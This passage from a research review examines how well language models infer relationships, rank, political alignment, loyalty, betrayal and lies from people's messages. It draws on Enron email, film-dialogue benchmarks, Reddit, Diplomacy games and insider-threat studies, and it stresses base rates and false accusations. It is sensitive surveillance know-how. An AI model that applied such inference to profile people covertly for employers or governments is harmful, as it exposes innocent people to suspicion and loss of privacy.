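where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0. The first measure, d′, is higher the better a model tells the two groups apart. The second, c, is 0 for an unbiased judge and positive for one that leans toward "stranger".

The best audio model, from Google's Gemini Pro line, recognised 19 of the 48 familiar pairs and wrongly called 3 of the 48 strangers familiar. After a small statistical correction, this gives a d′ of 1.21 and a c of 0.86. The human majority vote on the audio had a d′ of 0.68 and a c of almost exactly 0. The model was therefore biased against answering "familiar", but it was right 19 of the 22 times it did. Someone who knew about this bias could lower the threshold for "familiar", which would raise the model's accuracy without improving its ability to tell the groups apart.

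The direction of the bias varied from model to model, so it isn't just a sensible assumption that most people are strangers. One audio model called all 96 pairs familiar, and another never used the word. GPT-5.4 may have got worse with more reasoning because models that reason longer need more explicit evidence before they call two people friends, but nobody has tested this.

### Why private messages should be easier

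Both tests probably understate what a model could learn from someone's messages, because neither included anything like Omar's question to Lena about Saturday with the kids. Girard and colleagues chose the ice-breaker game because its content reveals so little about the relationship. They point out that in ordinary conversation, strangers ask each other basic questions, such as what they study, while friends refer to things they both know. Guan and colleagues used whole conversations of up to five minutes, but these took place in a studio and were guided by prompts.

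Messages also contain names, plans, in-jokes, money matters and words such as "Mum", and they accumulate over years. Pooling many texts by the same people helps in related tasks. The log already shows which pairs have exchanged hundreds of messages, so the owner of a message corpus rarely needs to know whether two people have ever met. The harder question is what kind of tie they have, and for that a few revealing lines can matter more than the tone of the rest. The model that distinguished an Enron employee's wife from his lover used such scattered hints, but only in a single mailbox. There is no large test of tie type on real private messages with verified answers.

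Film scripts are at the opposite extreme, since screenwriters have to quickly show the audience who the characters are to each other. In *Are they lovers or friends?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,100 dialogues from English and Korean scripts and asked nine models to name the relationship between the speakers. The models scored around 75 to 80 percent in English and 58 to 69 percent in Korean.

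Native or similarly fluent speakers had labelled the possible relationships in each dialogue as highly likely, less likely or unlikely. According to the October 2025 version of the paper, the models chose an unlikely relationship in 10 to 25 percent of their answers. Models built for reasoning did little better, and reasoning sometimes amplified social biases. The test measures agreement with human readers, who can all misread a real exchange in the same way. Some of the models' training data probably also included the films or descriptions of them.

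Real messages contain more facts about the relationship than the small talk in an ice-breaker game, but fewer than a script, because their writers have no audience to inform. Two people who have been married for 20 years may exchange little except shopping lists and train times.

### How power shows in writing

The type of relationship sometimes determines who has authority, as with a teacher and a pupil. More often, a reader has to infer it from how the two people write to each other, and linguists have identified several cues.

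Requests are the most obvious sign of who has power. *Author Commitment and Social Power* (Prabhakaran, Ganeshkumar and Rambow, 2018) studied Enron email threads, using organisation charts to establish who outranked whom. Superiors made more requests, while subordinates hedged more. Relative to the length of their messages, subordinates used 48 percent more statements they did not fully commit to, such as "the report may be late". The largest difference was in statements attributed to somebody else, such as "Sara thinks the report will be late", which subordinates used 65.3 percent more. This is probably because part of a subordinate's job is to tell the boss what other people think. Both groups made plain, confident statements about equally often.

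The same word can suggest that the writer is a superior or a subordinate, depending on the sentence. "I need the figures" is typical of a superior, while "do you need the figures?" and "if I need the figures" are typical of a subordinate. A subordinate writes "I will check", and a superior writes "can you check?"

Politeness and the mirroring of another person's language are also cues to who has power. *The Shape of Power* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) reviews earlier work on Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange in which powerful people tended to be less polite. It also describes a 2012 study by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, who found that people with less power tend to mirror the language of people with more. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) lists this mirroring and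 differences in pronoun use among the well-documented effects of power on how people talk.

The mirroring involves function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns, which people choose with little thought. For one class of these words, the echo from person a to person b is

P(b uses the class in a reply, given that a has just used it) − P(b uses the class in a reply to a).

Suppose 60 percent of Omar's replies to Ruth contain an article, and this rises to 70 percent when the message he is answering contains one. His echo of Ruth is then 0.10. If Ruth's echo of Omar is only 0.02, he is adapting to her more than she is to him, which suggests that she has more power. But echoes this small take many exchanges to measure, because differences this size would appear by chance in a handful of replies.

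These tendencies hold across many people, but they are much weaker evidence about any one pair. Prabhakaran and colleagues used a program to predict which of two people in a thread was the superior. Adding their labels for hedged and reported statements to its word features raised its accuracy only from 70.2 to 70.8 percent, even though the average superior and the average subordinate differed by 48 and 65 percent on those labels. The gain was small partly because such statements are rare and most of a short thread contains none.

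### Bosses and subordinates at Enron

The first attempts to infer rank from Enron's email counted words and short phrases. In 2011, Philip Bramsen and colleagues trained a classifier that could tell messages to people of higher status from messages to people of lower status 78.1 percent of the time. In 2012, Eric Gilbert studied phrases that signal workplace hierarchy. In 2014, Prabhakaran and Rambow made the task harder by giving their program only one email thread at a time. The program also used the thread's structure, such as how often people replied and how many others were included, and was right 73.0 percent of the time.

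Those programs treated everything one person had written to another as a single block of text. *Power Networks* (Lam, Xu and colleagues, 2018) kept the emails separate. Its program turns each word into a list of 100 numbers that reflects how people use it. A neural network scans each email for telling phrases, and a second network then processes the results in the order the emails were sent. Lam and colleagues hid greetings and signatures so that the program could not get a person's job title from them.

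On single threads, this program picked the superior 80.4 percent of the time. A simpler version, which kept the emails separate but ignored their order, did best when it had every message between two people, at 83.0 percent. The team's comparison classifier, based on words and phrases, reached 70.0 percent on that task. Bramsen and colleagues used different records of who outranked whom, so their 78.1 percent isn't directly comparable.

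These cues can mislead the program. When one subordinate told colleagues not to use a file-transfer site while the writer was away, the program took the writer for a superior. The writer's authority probably came from knowing how the site worked. When a superior sent a draft letter with thanks and holiday wishes, the program took the sender for a subordinate, a mistake anyone could make about Ruth by judging her from her politest email.

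These scores make the task look easier than it would be for someone with an unfamiliar set of messages. Lam and colleagues, like Prabhakaran and Rambow before them, left out pairs of equal rank, so one person in every pair was senior and the program only had to choose which. In a real company, most pairs of people who write to each other are not boss and subordinate. If three in ten pairs had a difference in rank and the program named a superior in every pair, only about 25 percent of its answers would be right, because every answer about a pair of equals would be wrong. A usable tool would first have to recognise equals, and these experiments did not test that.

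The program may also have learned to recognise individual writers. Lam and colleagues divided their data by threads or pairs, and one manager can belong to many pairs, so the same manager could have appeared in both the training and test data. All of these results also come from Enron, and Prabhakaran and colleagues also worry that the company's habits may not be typical.

Even so, reading the text appears to work better than counting messages did at Microsoft. However, the researchers there were trying to rebuild whole reporting charts, which is harder than choosing between two people.

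### Power and shared goals in film scenes

General-purpose language models don't need to be trained on Enron charts, but researchers have mostly tested them on films and videos. Atif and colleagues built the SocLens dataset from 38 scenes in French films and 62 in Egyptian ones. For every pair of characters, two native speakers of the film's language independently described what kind of relationship they had, which had more power, and whether they wanted the same thing. The models received the dialogue and summaries of the scene and of the film up to that point.

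Atif and colleagues scored agreement with a statistic called Gwet's AC2, which allows for lucky matches. If two judges agree in a share p of cases, and chance alone would produce agreement in a share e, the score is (p − e) / (1 − e), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. These are the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Judgement | French: Gemini | French: humans | Egyptian: Gemini | Egyptian: humans |
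|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship category | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Difference in power | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Alignment of goals | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Alignment of goals, as the characters see it | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.93 |

Gemini agreed with people about the relationship category nearly as well as people agreed with one another. It fell far short of human agreement on power, though people often disagreed about power too, which limits how well any model could score. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored similarly on power in French, at 0.34, but only 0.12 in Egyptian Arabic.

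Of these tests, the scores for goals come closest to measuring alliances. On the French scenes, Gemini judged whether two characters wanted the same thing about as consistently as people did. It was much worse at judging whether the characters believed they were on the same side, and GPT-5.1 was worse still, scoring 0.32 in French and 0.17 in Egyptian Arabic. The characters' own view may matter most for predicting betrayal, because someone who wrongly thinks a colleague is an ally will still behave like an ally.

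Models also often described a character's power as legitimate authority when annotators thought the character was using threats or rewards. The boundary isn't always clear. In scenes from a film about an abusive father, one annotator saw paternal authority where the other saw coercion. But an error that consistently favours the person in control could be serious if a model were screening messages for domestic abuse or forced labour.

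In the Egyptian scenes, the models also guessed characters' religion from common expressions such as "inshallah" (God willing), though annotators usually thought there was too little evidence to tell. Text-only models' agreement with people on religion ranged from 0.19 to 0.53, compared with 0.85 between the annotators. A government that used such a model to sort people by religion would be relying partly on these expressions.

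*PIVOTS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores for power, using short video clips with transcripts. Models rated how one person sees the relationship with the other on six five-point scales, including a power scale that runs from equal to hierarchical. GPT-5 chose the right point on the power scale for 65.1 percent of items from one set of videos and 73.7 percent from a second set, taken from YouTube. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3 and 69.5 percent. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

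GPT-5 may not be this good, for two reasons. First, it wrote the first draft of the answers and the researchers changed only about a quarter of them, so it was partly graded against its own answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated its score. Second, random choice is too low a standard if one answer is much more common than the others, which seems to be the case for power in the YouTube clips. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 80.4 percent there when given only the pictures, but 67.9 percent when given the words as well.

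In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed words that give a relationship away, such as "father", "boss" and "Your Honor". This lowered Qwen's transcript-only score for power from 56.8 to 55.1 percent on one set and from 60.2 to 53.6 percent on the other. These words helped, but most of the score did not depend on them, so hiding job titles in a company's messages would probably do little to hide its hierarchy.

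Having a model argue both sides may improve its judgements of power. In *Identifying Power Relations in Conversations using Multi-Agent Social Reasoning*, Wu, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) had language models give reasons for different readings of a conversation, drawing on theories from social science, and then evaluate those reasons. They combined the evaluations into the most consistent answer using a factor graph, a diagram of how separate judgements bear on one another. This method did better than ordinary prompting, but it is unlikely to close a gap as large as the one in SocLens, given how little similar methods improved judgements of tie type.

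### The newest models

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well the strongest models available at the end of 2026 infer tie type or rank. The newest models in these experiments are Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in FriendBench, GPT-5.4 in Guan and colleagues' work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in SocLens. Some of the weak results come from much older models. For example, GPT-4o mini got the best score on FriendBench's transcripts.

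A related test does include newer models. In *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had language models act out everyday scenes in which one character had a hidden motive. For instance, a colleague helping someone might be genuinely supportive or trying to undermine them. The researchers assigned the motives, so they knew the right answers. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash identified the motive almost perfectly when they could read everything that happened. A majority vote among ten people was right 97 percent of the time.

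This is a considerable ability, and closer to judging loyalty than anything in the tests of relationship type. But the scenes were easier to judge than real life because there were only two possible motives, the researchers had designed the cases to be clear-cut, and another language model played the character. A real colleague with something to hide might avoid putting it in writing.

The models did much worse when they had only one character's account of the same events. No model was right more than 81 percent of the time from that character's first message, compared with 88 percent for the human majority. The models were also easily swayed by the narrator's slant. When the narrator leaned toward the wrong conclusion, the scores of the eight models that usually committed to an answer fell by 6.9 to 12.5 points, while the human score fell by 3.6. The scoring gives partial credit for declining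 to answer. When one narrator was suspicious of a new volunteer who had only been respectful and keen to learn, Grok 4.5 called the volunteer's behaviour "a classic ingratiation tactic".

An employer or a police force often has the messages of only one of the two people. If Lena had spent months complaining about Ruth to friends outside the office, the output of a model given only Lena's messages might reflect her opinion of Ruth as well as the facts.

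## Can models detect alliances, political loyalty and coming betrayal?

Lena and Omar resent the same deadline, work for the same company and plan to stand up to Ruth together. None of this shows whether Lena would still back Omar on Thursday if Ruth offered her a promotion to drop the plan. People use "loyalty" loosely to mean sharing an opinion, belonging to a group, cooperating at present, or staying with someone when leaving would bring a benefit. People often do one of these without the others. A party member can despise the party's leader, two rivals can cooperate for a month because both gain from it, and a company's loudest critic may turn down a better offer from a competitor.

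Opinions, membership and cooperation leave regular traces in text because people constantly act on them. They express the same opinions across many subjects, pick up a group's vocabulary, and have to agree on who will do what by when. But loyalty in the strict sense may leave no trace until something tests it. An employee whom no rival has tried to hire writes much the same emails whether or not she would leave, and someone who has already decided to leave has good reason to keep writing as before.

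Ground truth for loyalty would therefore have to come from people who had a known chance to gain by defecting. For example, if a competitor tried to recruit a whole department, a researcher with everyone's earlier messages and a record of who received and accepted offers could test whether a model identifies the people who left. The messages of those who stayed would be just as important, because the false-alarm rate can't be calculated without them.

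### Political views in ordinary conversation

Political alignment is easier to check, because many people state it openly. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could guess people's alignment from posts about other things. They sampled 1,000 users from each of two partisan Reddit forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, leaving out anyone whose comments there had a negative average score. They collected up to 100 recent comments by each user, discarded those from the two partisan forums, and combined the rest into one text per forum for each user. For each text, GPT-4o had to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" and rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

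On single texts from non-political forums, GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 0.606, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. Pooling each user's texts raised the score to 0.799. The two groups were almost equal in size, so the model was still wrong about roughly one user in five.

Lee and colleagues tried three pooling rules. Majority vote takes the commonest answer. The confidence-weighted average counts "Democratic" as 0 and "Republican" as 1, weights each answer by its confidence, and rounds the result. The maximum-confidence rule keeps only the texts with that user's highest confidence rating and takes a majority vote among them. Suppose an invented user has five texts:

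| Subject of the text | Model's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Football | Republican | 1 |
| Cars | Republican | 1 |
| Cooking | Republican | 2 |
| Films | Democratic | 2 |
| Health | Democratic | 5 |

Majority vote classifies this user as a Republican, three to two. The weighted average is (1 + 1 + 2) / (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 5) = 4/11, or 0.36, which rounds to 0 and classifies the user as a Democrat. The maximum-confidence rule, which uses only the health text here, also classifies the user as a Democrat.

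The 0.799 score came from the maximum-confidence rule, which used on average only 2.4 of a user's 21 non-political texts. The rule worked because GPT-4o did no better than chance on the texts where its confidence was lowest but scored above 0.8 where it was highest. Most of what people write reveals little about their politics, and a long record helps mainly because it is more likely to contain something revealing. In a separate comparison with older classifiers, the same rule scored only 0.689, probably because Lee and colleagues divided the texts into five test sets, which left fewer per person to choose from.

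Some of these "non-political" texts came from political forums. GPT-4o sorted the forums by their descriptions, and it classed r/Anarcho_Capitalism, r/FOXNEWS and r/MarchAgainstNazis as non-political. When Lee and colleagues used another program to remove texts that looked political, the pooled score fell to 0.722. Even that may be a little high, because the program was not very good at recognising political texts.

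Some topics reveal political loyalty much better than others. Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 3,511 Debate.org users who had named their party on their profiles. It did almost as well on debates about religion (0.742) as on debates about politics (0.750), and much worse on sport, music and fashion. On Reddit, its confidence was high for texts that mentioned Tesla or Taylor Swift. Some of the most useful words, such as "abortion", were about equally common on both sides, so the model must have drawn on how people used them as well as how often.

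Political loyalty could be easier or harder to infer from private messages than in the Reddit test. People may be franker in private, but friends who already agree have little reason to argue. The Reddit test also left out moderates and everyone else who avoids partisan forums, and it gave the model only two answers to choose from. Newer models would probably do better, though nobody seems to have published a comparable test of one. The users were mostly free to write what they liked, unlike people whose government punishes dissent. The labels record which forum a person belonged to and was welcome in, so they don't distinguish people who will later switch parties from people who won't.

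### Finding agreements

Researchers often study alliances using the board game Diplomacy, because it produces both private messages and a record of what players did next. Seven players compete for control of Europe around 1914. They negotiate in private, mostly in pairs, and then all submit their orders at the same time. Their promises are not binding, but they need allies because there are no dice and a unit usually wins a battle only if other units support it.

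Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, tried to detect these alliances from the messages. They checked by hand whether each pair of players in each round of five games had agreed on what a particular unit would do. They found an agreement in only 444 of 16,962 cases, or 2.6 percent.

GPT-4o did poorly when the researchers just asked it to find the agreements. Its precision was 0.26 and its recall 0.47, so about three-quarters of the agreements it reported were not real and it missed about half of the real ones. Combining GPT-4o with a smaller model trained on Diplomacy raised precision to 0.63, but recall was still only 0.48. In this method, GPT-4o first lists the places that two players mention. The smaller model then predicts each unit's next move twice, once as if the two had not talked and once in light of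 their conversation. If the prediction changes and the players discussed the place in question, they have probably made a deal.

Kulkarni and colleagues then ran the combined method on 135 more games. Players kept 8,344 of the 11,008 agreements it detected, or 76 percent. The true share may be lower, because the method works partly by predicting moves and so is likely to pick up deals that players were about to keep.

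To predict which agreements would hold, the researchers gave each player i a score for an agreement α with player j:

w<sub>i</sub>(α) = V<sub>i</sub>(α) × V<sub>j</sub><sup>i</sup>(α).

V<sub>i</sub>(α) is the agreement's value to player i, and V<sub>j</sub><sup>i</sup>(α) is how likely i should think j is to keep it. The agreement's overall score is the product of the two players' scores. The team compared each agreement with other orders the same units could have followed. The agreement ranked first in 74 percent of cases in which the players kept it and in 26 percent of those in which they broke it.

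Much of this success comes from the board, because programs that have learned from many games can estimate what each move is worth to each player. In the office, that would be like knowing what Lena earns, what she wants from her career and what Ruth can offer her. A message corpus might contain some of that, but nobody can calculate what betraying Omar is worth the way a program can for taking Munich.

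Messages can also make people look more united than they are. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) describes a small model that looks for disagreements hidden beneath apparent agreement. Its developers trained it on two-person dialogues with planted disagreements, then tried it on real meetings, where it found some hidden disagreements. The model writes multiple-choice questions about the topic discussed, and different answers from the participants count as evidence that they disagree. The developers advise checking any result with the participants before acting on it, but someone secretly reading Lena and Omar's messages can't ask them questions.

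Trust is even harder to score because it has no equivalent of a game's written orders. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a series of conversations between an invented professor and an invented student. The model described trust as growing when the student prepared well and as strained when he missed his deadlines, as most readers would. It also credited the professor with advice he never gave. The pilot had no independent measure of trust, so it can't show whether a model would detect distrust that the speakers were hiding.

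### Betrayal in Diplomacy

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) looked for early signs of betrayal in 145,000 messages from 249 online games of Diplomacy. They counted two players as friends if they had supported each other's units for at least three seasons, the game's half-year turns. A friendship counted as betrayed if it ended in at least two hostile acts, and the betrayer was whoever attacked first.

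Niculae and colleagues matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar stage of the game. Newer friendships break more often. One that was two seasons old had a 35 percent chance of ending, compared with 23 percent for one of ten seasons or more. A program could otherwise have used a friendship's age to help predict betrayal without reading any messages. They also used only messages sent before the last friendly act, while the victim still trusted the betrayer enough to help.

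Future betrayers were unusually positive, were slightly more polite than their victims, and wrote less about future plans. In one game, Austria answered Germany's proposal with "Sounds like a perfect plan!" and then invaded. Niculae and colleagues suspect that betrayers overcompensate for what they are about to do. In lasting friendships, the two players were about even on these measures. Statistically, the clearest imbalance was in how many messages each player sent, which anyone with the metadata could see.

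As the attack approached, betrayers became even more positive but less polite, while victims became more polite and made more requests. The requests may have strained the friendship, or the victims may have sensed that something was wrong and tried to repair it.

These signs are weak. A classifier that combined them distinguished friendships that would end in betrayal from lasting ones with 57 percent accuracy, compared with 52 percent for always choosing the more common outcome. A second classifier, built to identify the season just before a friendship's last friendly act, had an F1 score of 0.31. Flagging every season would have scored about 0.25, since 14 percent of the seasons were of this kind.

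The classifier's advantage over the victims is less impressive than it sounds, because the data contain only betrayals that took the victim by surprise. Players who saw an attack coming would have stopped helping or struck first. Niculae and colleagues acknowledge that the way they built the dataset explains the victims' poor performance.

The classifier also relied on simple features, such as the share of positive sentences. A current language model could track the players' promises and detect conflicts between them. The best models identified hidden motives almost perfectly in Taubenfeld and colleagues' invented scenes, so they might also predict betrayal much better than the classifier did, but nobody appears to have repeated the betrayal test with them. Simply asking a weak model isn't enough. In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a small Llama model flagged nearly half of all Diplomacy messages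 as deceptive.

Even a strong result in Diplomacy might not carry over to other settings. Winning alone carries more prestige in the game than sharing a victory, so everyone expects betrayal sooner or later. A player who betrays a friend may lose nothing outside the game, whereas an employee who betrays a colleague may lose a job, a reputation and an old friend.

### The friend of my friend

With friendly ties written as +1 and hostile ties as −1, balance theory lets an analyst who knows two sides of a triangle guess the third:

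A<sub>ik</sub> = A<sub>ij</sub> × A<sub>jk</sub>.

The friend of my friend is therefore my friend, and the enemy of my friend is my enemy.

If everyone in a group has a friendly or hostile tie to everyone else and every triangle obeys the rule, the group forms either one camp or two hostile ones. Any two friends of a given member, say Ruth, must be friends with each other, and so must any two of her enemies, while each of her friends must be an enemy of each of her enemies. Ruth and her friends therefore form one camp, and her enemies, if she has any, form the other. Real groups don't divide this neatly, but a program can look for the division that leaves the fewest hostile ties within camps and friendly ties between them. A language model could read the messages to judge whether each tie is friendly or hostile.

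Errors build up quickly in this kind of reasoning. Suppose a model reads each sign correctly 80 percent of the time, its mistakes are independent, and the rule holds for 80 percent of triangles. The product of two signs is correct if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time. The guess about the third tie is then right 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

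Researchers can also build the rule into the labels they use to test it. Niculae and colleagues counted two Diplomacy players as hostile if one supported an enemy of the other. That makes sense in a war game, where supporting someone's enemy harms them, but using those labels as evidence that the friends of enemies are enemies would be circular.

Inference from associates becomes guilt by association when an analyst treats a raised probability as a finding about a person. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 employees are planning to leave with its client list. Each of the 10 is in touch with 20 colleagues, two of whom are part of the plan. A contact of a known plotter is ten times as likely to be plotting as an employee picked at random (10 percent against 1 percent). This helps an analyst decide where to look next, but 18 of each plotter's 20 contacts are innocent.

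A program that passes suspicion along ties can also count the same evidence twice. Omar looks suspicious because he writes to Lena, Lena then looks more suspicious because she writes to Omar, and each round raises both scores without any new evidence. The program would also mark Tom because Lena sent him a message, even though he never answered it. It would repeatedly flag union representatives, company lawyers and others whose jobs bring them into contact with unhappy people.

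Reading the messages could clear some of these people. If Tom had told Lena to leave him out of it, a model would detect that. But an analyst who tells a model that Lena is a suspect may slant its assessment of Tom, as slanted narrators did in the tests by Taubenfeld and colleagues.

### Disloyal employees

Companies have tried for years to find disloyal staff through their email. In security, an insider threat is someone with legitimate access who might steal from an organisation or sabotage it. One obvious approach is to look for angry people.

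*How often is Employee Anger an Insider Risk I?* (Shaw, Payri and colleagues, 2013) tested the link between anger and insider risk on a random sample of Enron emails. Human raters scored each email for negative feeling and, separately, for signs of insider risk, such as a sense of victimhood or an obsession with a particular target. About 20 percent of the emails were mildly negative, and fewer than 1 percent were more strongly negative. Every email with a sign of risk was also negative, but only 16.3 percent of the negative emails had any sign of risk. Someone who searched for negative emails would therefore find mostly ordinary grumbling, and even a sign of risk does not mean that the sender will steal anything.

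Shaw and colleagues also mention that threat specialists distinguish "howlers", who complain and make threats, from "hunters", who plan quietly and may be more dangerous. When Omar writes that he has stopped caring what happens to the company, he sounds like a howler. A hunter in the same office might send cheerful emails until the day they stole the client list.

Experiments suggest that people who are secretly working against their colleagues write differently. *Developing an 'Insider Language Index' as a composite measure* (Martlew, Ball and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-hour simulation by Paul Taylor and colleagues in which participants investigated organised crime and communicated only by email. Partway through, the organisers gave a quarter of them an incentive to act as insiders. The insiders' emails contained more words such as "I" and "me", more negations such as "can't", and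 more words such as "ought" and "should". Martlew and colleagues found a similar pattern in 54 interviews held after a workplace simulation, nine of them with insiders, who referred to themselves more and used more negative emotion words.

This is nearly the reverse of Diplomacy, where future betrayers were unusually positive. The difference makes sense because a Diplomacy player has to keep one victim happy, while the insiders had to do a secret job on top of their normal one. But a tool tuned to detect one kind of betrayal could wrongly judge the people responsible for another kind to be loyal.

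The simulations are also limited as tests of loyalty because the organisers chose who would be an insider. The results show how a secret task affects people's language, but not who would have accepted a bribe. To study that, researchers would have to offer everyone the money and see who took it.

Commercial tools have done badly on real email. MITRE's *Sentiment Analysis Research*, an undated summary by the American non-profit, describes a test of five text-analysis tools on 22,644 email threads from 1,086 people. Behavioural scientists had coded the emails by hand, and all five tools fell short of the precision and recall that insider-threat teams need. The tools were probably older than today's language models, but MITRE also points to a lack of known bad cases to test against, which a better model wouldn't solve.

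Some researchers test models on invented cases. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used language models both to write computer logs, in which 1 percent of the entries were threats, and to look for those threats. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) used the CERT dataset, which simulates 18 months at a company with 2,000 employees, 99 of them malicious. One model gave each sequence of ten logged events 17 risk scores, and another used the scores to decide whether the sequence was malicious. The best version had a recall of 94.5 percent and a precision of 48.6 percent.

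That precision is barely better than the 46 percent that would have come from flagging every run, since malicious runs made up 46 percent of the test set. Flagging every run would also have given a recall of 100 percent. The published figures imply that the system flagged about 86 percent of the harmless runs. These runs also came from the 99 malicious employees, so the test included nobody who was innocent throughout. Alghamdi and colleagues say that precision would be lower on realistic data. They used fairly small models, and a stronger one might do better, but it would still be detecting theft rather than judging loyalty. The most useful clues were the use of USB drives and access to sensitive files, which are signs of a theft already under way.

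No published study appears to have validated a test of loyalty on real private messages. Shaw and colleagues came closest, because they scored messages by people known to have harmed their organisations, and both of their scales distinguished these from the Enron sample. But those people were identified because they had already acted. The study also did not compare them with employees who had faced the same temptation and resisted it, the people a loyalty test would be most likely to accuse wrongly.

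## Can models tell who is lying?

Lies are easier to study than loyalty because researchers can ask people to lie. When half the statements are lies, programs judge single statements correctly about three times in four. Lies are probably much rarer in private messages, so most of the people flagged by a program this accurate would be honest. A method that also estimates who would gain from a proposal has done far better, but only in a board game, and it missed most of the lies.

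### Single statements

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) is the largest review of lie detection by computer. It covers 289 reports from 25 years of research, up to the end of 2025, and pools the scores of 3,653 programs from 161 of them. The pooled accuracy was 74.4 percent, adjusted to a test in which half the statements are lies. People who rely on their own judgement often do no better than chance. Trained coders who score statements by hand, for example for sensory detail, reach about 70 percent.

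The way researchers set up a test affects the score more than the kind of program they use. Loconte and colleagues estimated the effect of each choice while holding the others constant:

| Choice | Compared with | Effect on accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people to lie or be honest, with no way to check what they write | Statements that researchers can check | +5.7 |
| Inferring lies from a decision such as a court's | Statements that researchers can check | −5.2 |
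| Experiments run online | Experiments run in person | +18.5 |
| Testing on a different dataset | Testing on other parts of the same dataset | −4.7 |
| Large language models | Older statistical classifiers | −1.2 |

Only 12.46 percent of the reports relied entirely on statements that researchers could check, such as descriptions of a video. More often, researchers told some participants to lie and others to be honest, and trusted them to do so. Some of these labels are wrong, because liars borrow from real memories and honest people get details wrong. Scores may still rise because people who are told to lie invent more obvious falsehoods than people who choose to lie. Using court decisions to label who lied lowers scores, because a model that judges the testimony correctly is marked wrong whenever the court was mistaken.

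Programs probably score higher in online experiments because these provide more examples to learn from. The drop in accuracy on a different dataset is an average, and in some studies accuracy fell to chance. For example, a classifier that had learned to recognise false opinions could not recognise false statements of intention. Fewer than a quarter of the programs in the review were tested on a different dataset. Anyone who has obtained a stranger's messages has to use a program trained on other data, because the messages come without labelled lies to learn from.

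The subject matter is also very different from that of private messages. Of the 289 reports, 120 were about fake reviews and only three were about intentions and promises. About a quarter of the reports used the same collections of hotel reviews, with genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and fake ones from paid crowdworkers. A program can score well on these by learning how the two groups of writers differ, without learning anything about lying.

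Loconte and colleagues conclude that lie detection has hit a ceiling of 70 to 75 percent, which larger language models have not raised. Their evidence is that several unrelated methods, both manual and automated, end up in the same range. The average score is 74.4 percent, but plenty of individual programs scored higher. Real differences between studies and datasets accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in scores, so the average describes past research better than it predicts what a particular program will achieve.

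The evidence on language models is limited. Only 12 of the 161 reports in the pooled analysis tested them, none of those 12 is from 2026, and researchers mostly just gave the models a prompt. Smaller language models trained on labelled lies did 3.5 points better than the older classifiers. The review therefore can't rule out that the models of late 2026 would do better. Accuracy may still have a ceiling, because liars and honest people may write such similar sentences that even a better model couldn't tell them apart from the text.

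### Truth bias

A newer experiment supports that explanation, though it didn't include the strongest models either. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, collected 700 statements: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony, and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. GPT-4o, Llama 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each judged every statement twice under each of seven theories of deception, once with a summary of the theory and once with passages from its main publications as well. That made 39,200 judgements.

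The models were right 54.6 percent of the time, a rate that Markowitz and Levine describe as typical of people. Always answering "true" would have done better, at 59.4 percent, because 416 of the 700 statements were true. The extra passages made no difference to accuracy.

The theories mainly changed how often the models judged statements true. Markowitz and Levine used that rate to measure truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are. Under truth-default theory, which holds that people are normally honest and normally believe each other, the models judged 88.1 percent of the statements true. Under the verifiability approach, which involves looking for details that somebody could check, they judged 32.2 percent true.

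Most of the statements were true, so plain accuracy favours a judge that tends to believe them. Under truth-default theory, the models recognised 88.7 percent of the truths but only 12.8 percent of the lies. Their accuracy was 57.9 percent, but the average of those two rates was 50.8 percent, about the same as guessing. The same average was 58.9 percent under the verifiability approach and 59.7 percent under the best theory, which expects honest accounts to contain more details and complications. Choosing a theory that suits written text therefore helped a little.

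Truth bias also depends on the situation. Markowitz and Levine describe earlier studies in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard judged nearly everything true, even when the prompt encouraged suspicion. Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to believe people's opinions of their friends but to disbelieve students questioned about cheating.

The new experiment showed the same bias toward judging people to be lying. In one set of cheating interviews, 94 of the 112 students were telling the truth. When the models were instructed to use interpersonal deception theory and given the extra passages, they judged 79 percent of these honest denials to be lies. The theory is about live interaction and fits a transcript poorly, but an employer who chose it for an internal investigation might not know that. An employer could also raise or lower the number of people judged to be lying in the same interviews by changing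 the instructions.

### Lies between people with something to gain

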